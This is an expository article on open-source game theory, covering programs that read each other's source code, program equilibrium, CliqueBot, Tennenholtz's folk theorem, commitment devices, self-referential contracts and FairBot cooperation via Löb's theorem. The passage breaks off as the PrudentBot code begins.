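# Open-source game theory: programs that read each other, conditional commitment, and commitment races

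## Games in which the players are programs

Open-source game theory is the study of games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action. In an ordinary game, players cannot see how the others will decide. Letting programs read each other makes some otherwise empty promises credible (the standard example is "I cooperate if you do") and stabilizes outcomes that self-interested players could not otherwise sustain. Economists and logicians began studying these games in the 1980s. The literature now covers software agents, human institutions with published rules, and the problems that arise when agents rush to commit before their rivals do.

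### Two games

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player wants an outcome, and when the outcome depends on chance, players care about their average payoff. Unless stated otherwise, the players choose simultaneously. The essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that "simultaneously" is more about information than timing, because it means that each player chooses without knowing what the others have chosen.

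The best-known game of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with its structure at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. In the table, Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
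|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, so defection is a dominant strategy. The same is true for Column, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. A move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it exists, and mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that isn't Pareto-efficient.

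Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player gains 2 by switching to defection.

The game of Chicken has a different difficulty. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve.

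| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | −20, −20 | −20, 10 |
| **Row dares** | 10, −20 | −100, −100 |

In Chicken, a driver who swerves gets −20 whatever the other driver does. A driver who dares gets 10 if the other swerves and −100 if the other also dares. Neither action is dominant, because each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. It also has a third, in which each driver dares with probability 3/11 and both actions have an average payoff of −20. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other one swerves. If both act on that preference, they crash. This is a case of miscoordination, in which the players aim at different efficient outcomes and together reach a bad one.

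### Binding oneself, with and without conditions

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own future action, and it is credible when the other players can verify that it binds. The simplest kind, an unconditional commitment, fixes an action outright. In Chicken, if Row throws the steering wheel out of the window and Column sees this, Column's best reply is to swerve, and Row wins 10. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they lose 100 each, which is the basic problem in what researchers call a commitment race.

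In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment by Row achieves nothing, because Row's action does not depend on Column's and so Column has nothing to gain by cooperating. If Row commits to cooperating, Column defects and gets 5, leaving Row with 0. If Row commits to defecting, Column defects too, as both would have done without the commitment. If Row commits to cooperating with probability $q$, Column still does better to defect, and Row's expected payoff is $1-q$.

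A conditional commitment makes one player's action depend on the other's. If Row is bound to the rule "cooperate if Column cooperates, otherwise defect", and Column knows this, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so cooperates. The rule must be binding. If Row had only announced it and Column cooperated, Row would then prefer to defect and get 5 instead of 3, and a Column who foresaw this would defect. Conditional commitments are also common in daily life. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver in heavy traffic who will make space for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car commits to moving along instead of staying in the gap.

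Row's rule works as written if Row acts second and can see what Column did. But in a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's action. If both players adopt the rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both rules, so the rules don't determine which one happens. The condition has to refer to something that already exists when the players act, which in a program game is the text of the other player's commitment.

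### The program game

Start from any ordinary game, the base game, with players $1,\dots,n$ and payoff functions $u_1,\dots,u_n$. In the program game built on it, each player $i$ picks a program $p_i$ from a set of allowed programs. The program receives the texts of the other programs as input and returns an action in the base game, or a set of probabilities over actions. With two players, player $i$'s payoff is

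$$u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big),$$

where $p_1(p_2)$ is the action that program 1 returns after reading program 2. If the programs randomise, the payoff is the average. The people who write the programs still choose simultaneously, each without seeing the other's submission. Only the programs see each other.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, supplied the solution concept. Write $U_i(p_1,\dots,p_n)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when the players submit $p_1,\dots,p_n$. These programs form a program equilibrium if there is no player $i$ and no alternative program $p'_i$ with

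$$U_i(p_1,\dots,p'_i,\dots,p_n) > U_i(p_1,\dots,p_i,\dots,p_n).$$

In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose strategies are programs.

These games assume that every program returns an action, but a program can fail to do so. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) considers the program most people would try first, which runs the opponent's program on its own text and responds to the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever stops. This problem has several solutions. Tennenholtz used a small language without loops, in which every program halts, and noted that a richer language would need a rule that each program reach an action whatever the others submit. Howard limited the time or the number of program steps. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) suggests either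 guaranteeing that programs halt or assigning a default action, such as defection, to any program that runs forever. Tennenholtz also assigned a large negative payoff to any player whose program breaks the rules of the language.

The programming language limits what programs can check about each other. Conditions in Tennenholtz's grammar test only whether two items are equal, so in a two-player game the only useful thing a program can check about its opponent is whether their texts match. That check is enough for cooperation.

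Different authors apply the model to different things. Tennenholtz was thinking of Internet agents, such as the simple proxies that bid for users on eBay, and he illustrated the Prisoner's Dilemma with two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also apply the idea to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. They mention legal contracts and price competition, which other game theorists had modelled in a similar way, and decentralised autonomous organisations, whose rules run as code, typically as smart contracts on a blockchain.

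Some of these fit the model less closely than others. A submitted program does what its text prescribes because the computer runs that text. A company can amend its bylaws or quietly ignore them, so a court, an auditor or someone else outside the model has to hold it to the published rules. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes the related point that people have only partial access to one another's intentions and so fall back on contracts, treaties and audits, which are costlier ways to make a commitment credible.

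### CliqueBot

The simplest program that achieves cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fits in two lines:

```
if the other program's text = my text: cooperate
else: defect
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with its clique, the programs identical to itself. If both players submit CliqueBot, each copy finds that the two texts match and cooperates, so each player gets a payoff of 3.

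If Column submits any other program, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so Row's CliqueBot defects. Column then gets 1 if the new program defects, 0 if it cooperates, and $1-q$ if it cooperates with probability $q$. All of these are less than the 3 that Column gets by submitting CliqueBot. The same holds for Row, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

The dominance argument no longer works, even though the payoffs are the same as before. That argument compared a player's possible actions while holding the opponent's *action* fixed. In the program game, a player who considers a change has to hold the opponent's *program* fixed, and that program's action can depend on what it reads. The next table shows the payoff to the program named at the left when it meets the program named at the top. CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore their input and always cooperate and defect, respectively. The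 last program is a CliqueBot with one extra space in its text.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | CliqueBot with a space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot with a space** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

DefectBot is no longer the best reply to every program, since it earns 1 against CliqueBot, while a copy of CliqueBot earns 3. CliqueBot isn't dominant either. Someone could write a program that cooperates only with DefectBot's exact text, and against that program DefectBot would earn 5 and CliqueBot 1. Open source code makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it. No program earns more than 1 against DefectBot, so two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium.

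CliqueBot carries little risk for the player who submits it, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. It therefore meets Barasz and colleagues' definition of an unexploitable program, one that never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Howard compared this to the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene would give its carriers a visible label and also dispose them to help anyone with that label. Mutants can exploit the carriers by having the label without the disposition to help. CliqueBot avoids this problem because its label is its entire program, so any program with the label also cooperates with its copies.

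### How a program can contain a test for its own text

A program that checks whether its opponent's text matches its own seems to need a copy of its own text inside it. That copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

One solution is to have the language provide the text. Tennenholtz's language has a keyword, MY PROGRAM, that stands for the text of whichever program contains it. He traced the idea to John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions to carry out and a file that programs can read and compare.

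Howard showed that no special keyword is necessary. His algorithm, first written out in plain English, consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. Following the instructions, the reader checks whether a candidate text begins with the quoted words and continues with those same words in quotation marks. If it does, the candidate is the same algorithm. This avoids the regress because the quotation has to contain only the instructions, not a further quotation. The algorithm uses its one stored copy twice, once without quotation marks and once with them.

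Howard's appendix does this in 37 lines of BASIC. Eighteen lines make the comparison, another eighteen store a copy of them as data, and the last line is END. The program reads its opponent line by line, compares the first half with the stored lines and the second half with the same lines preceded by the word DATA, and prints "Same Program" or "Different Program".

A quine is a program that reproduces its own text without being given it as input. Kleene's recursion theorem, a general result of computability theory, guarantees that programs in any general-purpose language can obtain their own text this way and compute with it. Oesterheld instead gives each program its own source code as a second input for convenience, and remarks that quines would yield all the same results.

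### One changed character

CliqueBot's main weakness is that it defects against programs that follow the same rule but are written differently. The two versions in the table above differ by a space, and they defect against each other. Howard noticed this problem at once. He wrote that inserting extra spaces in one line of his BASIC program, and adjusting the matching data line, produces a new program that recognises itself but not the original. A population of such programs would split into types that cooperate internally but defect against each other over trivial differences. Barasz and colleagues compare this to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

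Two players who both understand the theory and want to cooperate will still almost certainly get 1 each if they write their CliqueBots separately. To get 3 each, they need to agree beforehand on one text, down to the last character. Once they have, neither has a reason to deviate and nobody has to police the agreement, but the equilibrium doesn't help them reach it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe equilibria of this type as very brittle, which seems fair.

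One patch is for a player to store a list of acceptable texts and cooperate with any program on it. Barasz and colleagues object that this fixes the set of partners in advance and leaves all the relevant reasoning outside the program. Howard suggested a program that looks for the subroutine its opponent uses in the Prisoner's Dilemma and compares only that with its own, so the rest of the two programs could differ. This seems better, but it requires more than comparing files, because the program must also establish that the matching subroutine is the one that will actually run.

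Howard proposed the subroutine test partly to answer the objection that two players running the same program are really one individual, so no genuine dilemma exists between them. He replied that with the test, the players can be as distinct as human twins and still cooperate. They also do not cooperate out of concern for each other, since CliqueBot's author wants only his or her own payoff. If each player valued the sum of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation would count as 6, cooperation by only one player as 5 and mutual defection as 2, so cooperation would already be dominant.

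Later authors built programs that check what the opponent will do instead of comparing texts. These programs either prove a statement about the opponent or run it.

### From Rapoport to Tennenholtz

The intuition behind CliqueBot dates back to at least 1966, when Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum get the same answer. He concluded that each player can treat the choice as one between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. The argument has never been widely accepted, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. In the 1980s Ken Binmore proposed making such ideas exact by treating the players as computing machines that exchange their Gödel numbers before play. A machine's Gödel number is a whole number that encodes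 its complete program. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

R. Preston McAfee seems to have been the first to show otherwise. His unpublished article "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions" (1984) contained a program that always returns an answer, cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Howard found the same result independently. He learned of McAfee's work only as his own paper went to print, and credited it there in a note.

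Howard also replaced the assumption that players know each other to be rational with the assumption that they can read each other's algorithms. He imagined a tournament, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which five self-recognising programs and five unconditional defectors each play all the others once. Each defector scores 9 points, while each self-recogniser scores 13, with 2 from each of the four other self-recognisers and 1 from each of the five defectors. A small group of invaders would do badly in a population of only self-recognisers, and Howard regarded this as a solution to the one-shot game in the same sense that tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, solves the repeated game.

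Ariel Rubinstein took up the idea in his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), as part of a wider study of players with limited reasoning ability. Oesterheld credits both Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with introducing program games as a general concept and with a theorem about the payoffs players can achieve in them.

Tennenholtz named the subject and formalized it. He used a grammar to specify the allowed programs, so that the set of strategies was well defined, and he presented program equilibrium as a precise meaning for the conditional moves that philosophers had discussed in connection with the Prisoner's Dilemma. His general construction extends well beyond that game. All the players submit the same program text, which specifies what each player does if the texts match and how to punish any player whose text differs. Such a text can support many outcomes, including mutual cooperation.

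## Which outcomes conditional commitments can sustain

Tennenholtz's general construction can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could get if the others did all they could to keep that player's payoff low. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after an older result about repeated games that circulated long before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players keep to an agreement because the others would punish a breach in later rounds. Tennenholtz achieved the same effect in a game played once, because programs that read each other can detect a breach before they act.

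### How far the others can push a player down

The theorem depends on how severely players can punish someone. Player $i$'s minmax value is

$$v_i=\min_{s_{-i}}\;\max_{a_i}\;u_i(a_i,s_{-i}),$$

where $a_i$ is an action of player $i$ and $s_{-i}$ lists the strategies of all the other players, each of whom may randomise independently. The others choose $s_{-i}$ to hurt player $i$ as much as they can, and player $i$ makes the best reply to it.

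In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Column cooperates with probability $q$. Row's best reply is to defect, which gives Row an expected payoff of $5q+(1-q)=1+4q$. Column minimizes this by never cooperating, so Row's minmax value is 1.

In Chicken, if Column dares with probability $p$, Row gets −20 by swerving and $10(1-p)-100p=10-110p$ by daring. Row can therefore always secure −20, and Column can prevent Row from getting more by daring with probability 3/11 or higher, so Row's minmax value is −20. Both games are symmetric, so Column's values are the same.

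### The theorem and its proof

Tennenholtz proved that there is a program equilibrium for every profile of independent strategies that gives each player $i$ at least their minmax value $v_i$. To play such a profile, all the players submit the same program, which contains each player's agreed strategy and, for each possible deviator $i$, the strategies the others use to hold $i$ down to $v_i$. The keyword MY INDEX gives each copy its player's number, so identical programs can play different strategies.

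```
for each other player i:
    if player i's text ≠ my text: play my part in punishing i, and stop
play my part of the agreed profile
```

If everyone submits this text, every comparison succeeds and the copies play the agreed profile. If player $i$ alone submits something else, the other copies find the mismatch and play their parts in punishing $i$. Whatever $i$'s program does, $i$ then gets at most $v_i$ on average, which is no more than $i$ gets under the agreement. No player gains by deviating alone, so the programs are an equilibrium. The proof doesn't need to cover two players deviating at once, since an equilibrium only has to withstand one deviator at a time. (Tennenholtz's text punishes whichever deviator comes first on its list.) CliqueBot is the special case in which the agreement is to cooperate and the punishment is to defect.

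Tennenholtz also claimed the converse, that no program equilibrium gives any player less than their minmax value $v_i$. With two players, this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least $v_i$. A player getting less could do better by submitting a program that always plays this strategy. With three or more players, an unconditional program may guarantee less than $v_i$, because the others can read it and tailor their punishment to it.

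*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) studies a closely related game in which players submit contracts instead of programs. The paper's 2009 draft notes that Tennenholtz's theorem leaves this possibility open. In Peters and Szentes's model, a contract may leave some of its owner's actions undecided until all the contracts are known. A player can therefore guarantee the minmax value by submitting a contract that rules nothing out and then choosing the best reply to the other contracts.

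### What becomes stable

The next table applies the theorem to some possible agreements in the two games.

| Agreement | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Sustainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** (minmax value 1) | | | |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 1/2 | 1.5 | 4 | yes |
| Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 1/3 | 1 | 4.33 | yes, just |
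| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0 | 5 | no |
| **Chicken** (minmax value −20) | | | |
| Row dares, Column swerves | 10 | −20 | yes |
| Both swerve | −20 | −20 | yes |
| Each dares with probability 3/22 | −17.95 | −17.95 | yes |
| Both dare | −100 | −100 | no |

Some of these agreements are very lopsided. Row can cooperate every time while Column cooperates one time in three, which gives Row a payoff of 1, the same as from mutual defection. Row still has no reason to deviate, because Column's program would then defect and Row would get at most 1.

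Conditional commitments can also sustain mutual swerving in Chicken. In the ordinary game, either driver would switch to daring if the other swerved. Here, if one driver dares, the other's program dares in return, and both lose 100. A human driver would probably back down rather than carry out such a damaging threat, but the threat works here because the program runs as written.

### Tossing a coin together

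The best equal split that independent randomisation can achieve in Chicken is −17.95 each, with the drivers daring so rarely that both swerve about three times in four. They could do much better with a shared fair coin. On heads, Row dares and Column swerves, and on tails they do the reverse. Each driver then averages $\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(-20)=-5$, and they never crash.

Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover this agreement. His programs can return probabilities, but the computer draws each player's action separately, so the two drivers' actions can't be correlated. He also considered only equilibria in which each player submits one program, leaving mixtures of programs for later work.

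Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, made the opposite choice for two-player games. Their commitment devices, which play the role of programs, each return one definite action, and the players randomise beforehand, when they choose their devices. The devices are less flexible than Tennenholtz's programs but sustain more outcomes, because they can combine the two players' random choices into one lottery.

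Each device in their construction has three parts: the joint lottery its owner wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same lottery, they add their two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the remainder to draw a pair of actions. In Chicken, the lottery might be that Row dares and Column swerves if the remainder is below one half, and the reverse otherwise. If Row's number is 0.7 and Column's is 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so Row dares and Column swerves. If the devices specify different lotteries, each plays its fallback action.

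In equilibrium, both players draw their numbers uniformly at random. The remainder is then uniform whatever number either player picks, so neither can change the lottery's odds. If one player names a different lottery, the other's device plays a fallback action that the other player drew from a minmax strategy. Each player can also play the base game without commitment, and the other player's device then has no information about which action they chose. With these devices, the players can reach every average of the base game's outcomes that gives each of them at least their minmax value.

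Kalai and colleagues also limit what their devices can react to, which is one of several ways to protect random punishments. When a punishment has to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, a device that could read the other device's fallback action would choose the best reply to it. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, where a player can punish by defecting or daring with certainty.

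The gain from joint randomisation depends on the base game. It adds no efficient outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because at least one player cooperates for certain in every efficient outcome, which leaves nothing to coordinate. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the gain with a different game. If both players fight, they get 2 each on average. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. The best equal payoff is 3⅛ each with Tennenholtz's programs and 5 each with a joint lottery. An outside coin would be enough in Chicken, where the loser of the toss would swerve anyway. In this game the loser would still prefer to fight, and the devices work because they also bind the loser to the result.

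Later models often assume the shared coin. Cooper and colleagues define a version of the program game in which all programs read the same random sequence, and DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the players a trustworthy randomisation device. Kalai and colleagues show how two people could do without such a device. Each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, along with a contract under which one of them wins if the numbers match and the other wins if they differ. Either player can make the odds even by choosing a number at random.

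### Contracts that refer to contracts

All these results require every combination of commitments to produce exactly one outcome, and conditional commitments easily fail to do so. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of final prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two players instead promise to match each other's action, more than one outcome satisfies both promises.

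Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each device respond to the other device itself, not to the action that device produces. In the shop example, each advertisement contains a posted price and a rule that responds to the competitor's *posted* price. Both shops then sell at $450. Nigel Howard had tried to solve the same problem in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy of reaction rules, each level responding to the one below, but few people applied his model, perhaps because it was so complex.

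This solution requires someone to specify the available devices in advance. Celik and Peters note in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that several papers on such contracts avoid an infinite regress by restricting which contracts players may offer, but that Peters and Szentes take a different approach.

Peters and Szentes start from Pennsylvania's income tax, which exempts residents of another state if that state has a reciprocal agreement. A reciprocal law seems to be one that exempts the residents of any state with a reciprocal law, which is circular. Spelling out the definition gives a law that exempts any state that exempts any state that exempts any state, and so on. A modeller could add "reciprocal law" to the list of options and stipulate that two of them lead to mutual exemption. Peters and Szentes object that the modeller would then be choosing the options to get the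 desired result. This approach would also require new special terms whenever the players' parts in the agreement differ.

They instead allow any contract that players can write as a finite text in a fixed formal language that includes arithmetic. Each text has a Gödel code, a whole number from which anyone can recover the text. A contract is a rule that takes the codes of the other contracts and returns an action, or a set of actions from which its owner may choose. The problem is then to write a contract that recognises its own code.

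Writing the code directly into the contract doesn't work in general. The contract "cooperate if the other code is $n$, otherwise defect" has a code of its own, which depends on $n$ and needn't equal $n$. Peters and Szentes therefore use a template with a blank, $x$:

> Cooperate if the other contract's code equals the code of the text produced by writing $x$ in the blank of text number $x$. Otherwise defect.

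The template is a text, so it has a code, say $t$. Writing $t$ in the blank produces a contract that refers to the text obtained by taking text number $t$, which is the template, and filling its blank with $t$. That text is the finished contract itself, so the contract cooperates exactly when the other player has offered the same contract. Howard's self-recognising BASIC program uses the same trick. Peters and Szentes extend it to contracts that refer to one another, so that one state might exempt fully and the other only partly.

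When players have no private information, conditional contracts can sustain any combination of actions that gives each player at least their minmax value, calculated without randomisation. If players can also randomise over contracts, as in Kalai and colleagues' model, they can achieve lotteries over combinations of actions, as long as the probabilities are rational numbers. With private information, the contracts sustain fewer outcomes than a central planner could achieve.

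The formal language also allows rules that no program can follow. A contract can cooperate with every text that describes the same function as a given one, which would remove CliqueBot's sensitivity to an extra space. But no program can decide in general whether two texts describe the same function, so a court or a computer could not always apply such a contract. Peters and Szentes see it as an advantage of their approach that a definable function always has a value, while a program may never halt. The contracts in their proof are computable, so the folk theorem does not depend on uncomputable ones.

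### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem shows that conditional commitments can sustain almost any agreement. Ordinary Chicken has three equilibria, but with conditional commitments and joint lotteries, the sustainable payoffs fill a triangle with corners at (−20, −20), (10, −20) and (−20, 10). The efficient outcomes make up the side between the last two corners, and range from Row always winning to Column always winning. The theorem doesn't predict which of them the players will reach, or even that the outcome will be efficient.

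This matters little when the players want the same outcome. In bargaining, they rank the efficient outcomes differently and disagree about which to choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) cites negotiations over climate change, nuclear proliferation and military disputes as examples. Even if the negotiators had programs that could enforce any treaty, they would still have to agree on one.

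The punishments in Tennenholtz's construction make this worse. If two drivers submit texts for different agreements, each program treats the other as a deviator. When the punishment is to dare, they crash, even if each driver chose the text that favours the other. The programs could punish more gently by daring with probability 3/11, which still holds a deviator to −20. A mismatch would then give each driver −20 on average. But a driver also gets −20 by accepting the other's favourite agreement, so neither would lose anything by holding out for a better one.

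A common reply is that players will settle on a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term for an outcome that stands out to everyone, often for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. This is plausible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious choice, and in Chicken, where a fair coin toss is. If each player expects the other to submit the text for the focal outcome, neither gains by submitting anything else. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to do so if they can talk first.

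However, the outcome that stands out in Chicken depends on the game's symmetry. Suppose we double all of Column's payoffs. Column's preferences don't change, because the units of a player's payoffs are arbitrary. A fair coin now gives Row −5 and Column −10, while a coin that lets Row win four times in nine gives both of them −6.67. An even chance of winning and an equal payoff are both natural ideas of fairness, but Row prefers the fair coin and Column prefers the weighted one. The players are bargaining again, this time over which principle of fairness to apply.

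Equal treatment can also conflict with efficiency. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two people choosing among three meeting times, with payoffs of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). If they choose different times, both get 0. Only the third time treats them equally, but either of the others would make one person better off and the other no worse off. If they can toss a coin together to choose between the first two times, each gets 2 on average.

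Players who agree on an outcome must still agree on the text of their programs. One text might let Row win Chicken when the remainder is below one half, and another when it is above. Both texts are fair, but they don't match. Kalai and colleagues' proof assumes that everyone knows in advance how numbers translate into outcomes. Programs that examine each other's behaviour instead of their wording could relax the requirement to agree on a text, but the players would still have to agree on which outcome to aim for.

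Talking beforehand helps players with the wording of their commitments more than with their conflict over outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite work by Matthew Rabin on talks before a bargaining game. Each player is guaranteed at least their own lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, but only if the players know each other's strategies. In Chicken, that guaranteed payoff would be −20, which a driver can get without any talks by swerving.

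Another option is to offer the players fewer commitments. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for sets of devices that sustain only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. In *Commitment Design* (2018), a preliminary draft, Xiong claims to prove that a suitably designed commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency. Ruling out inefficient outcomes would help by removing most of the triangle in Chicken, but it would leave the side from (10, −20) to (−20, 10), where the whole conflict over who gives way remains. If the designer narrows the choice further, the players have reason to fight over the design.

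## Cooperation by proving what the other program will do

CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that would have cooperated with it. A more flexible program would look at what its opponent is going to do. Barasz and colleagues call the simplest such program FairBot:

```
if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with me: cooperate
else: defect
```

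A program can refer to itself because it can obtain its own text by quining. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot, which always cooperates, will cooperate. It defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even if they were written separately and in different programming languages. This is much harder to see, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and neither has an instruction to go first. It might seem that both would find no proof and defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

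### Proofs about proofs

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA is only about numbers, but numbers can encode text, so the statement "program X cooperates when it reads program Y" can be translated into arithmetic.

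Numbers can encode proofs too. For any statement $\varphi$ there is a sentence of arithmetic, written $\Box\varphi$, which means that some number encodes a PA proof of $\varphi$. This is different from $\mathsf{PA}\vdash\varphi$, which is our own claim, made from outside the system, that PA proves $\varphi$. Three rules connect the two:

- If $\mathsf{PA}\vdash\varphi$, then $\mathsf{PA}\vdash\Box\varphi$. Once a proof exists, PA can verify that it exists.
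- $\mathsf{PA}\vdash\Box(\varphi\to\chi)\to(\Box\varphi\to\Box\chi)$. A proof of "if $\varphi$ then $\chi$" and a proof of $\varphi$ combine into a proof of $\chi$.
- $\mathsf{PA}\vdash\Box\varphi\to\Box\Box\varphi$. PA can itself carry out the reasoning behind the first rule.

It is tempting to add $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, the principle that whatever PA proves is true. We may well believe this, but PA can't prove it for every $\varphi$. According to Löb's theorem,

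$$\text{if}\quad \mathsf{PA}\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi,\quad\text{then}\quad \mathsf{PA}\vdash\varphi.$$

PA can therefore prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it proves anyway. *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA proved the harmless-sounding claim "if the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself, which is false.

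When $\varphi$ is a contradiction such as $0=1$, the statement $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ amounts to "PA is consistent". Löb's theorem then implies that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself, built by the same method of filling a blank with a text's own code that Peters and Szentes used for contracts. In words, $\psi$ is "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". Assume that PA proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. PA then proves each of these lines:

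1. $\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\to\varphi)$, by the construction of $\psi$.
2. $\Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi)$, because anyone with a proof of $\psi$ has a proof of $\Box\psi\to\varphi$.
3. $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$, because $\Box\psi$ already implies $\Box\Box\psi$.
4. $\Box\psi\to\varphi$, by the assumption.
5. $\psi$, because line 4 is exactly what $\psi$ asserts.
6. $\Box\psi$, because line 5 is a proof of $\psi$.
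7. $\varphi$, from lines 4 and 6.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Take two FairBots with different texts. Let $A$ be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and $B$ the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Barasz and colleagues' proof has five lines, all provable in PA:

1. $\Box A\to B$ and $\Box B\to A$. If a proof exists that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, and the same holds the other way round. PA can verify this by examining the two programs.
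2. $(\Box A\wedge\Box B)\to(A\wedge B)$. This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(\Box A\wedge\Box B)$. Anyone who can prove that both cooperate can prove it of each.
4. $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B)$. This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. $A\wedge B$. Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "both cooperate" as $\varphi$.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft.

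Mutual defection would also have fitted the two programs' rules, since both would defect if no proof of cooperation existed. But FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects only by default. A proof that both will cooperate therefore causes them to cooperate, while FairBot has no rule that makes it defect in response to a proof of defection.

FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proof system is sound, meaning the system proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, and by soundness the opponent does. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program gets 3 if FairBot still cooperates, because the new program must be cooperating too. If FairBot defects, the player gets at most 1.

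### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, though it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault and defend the point with a facetious example. Someone with a cold could see the virus as a player that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, runs two proof searches:

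```
if PA proves "the other program cooperates with me"
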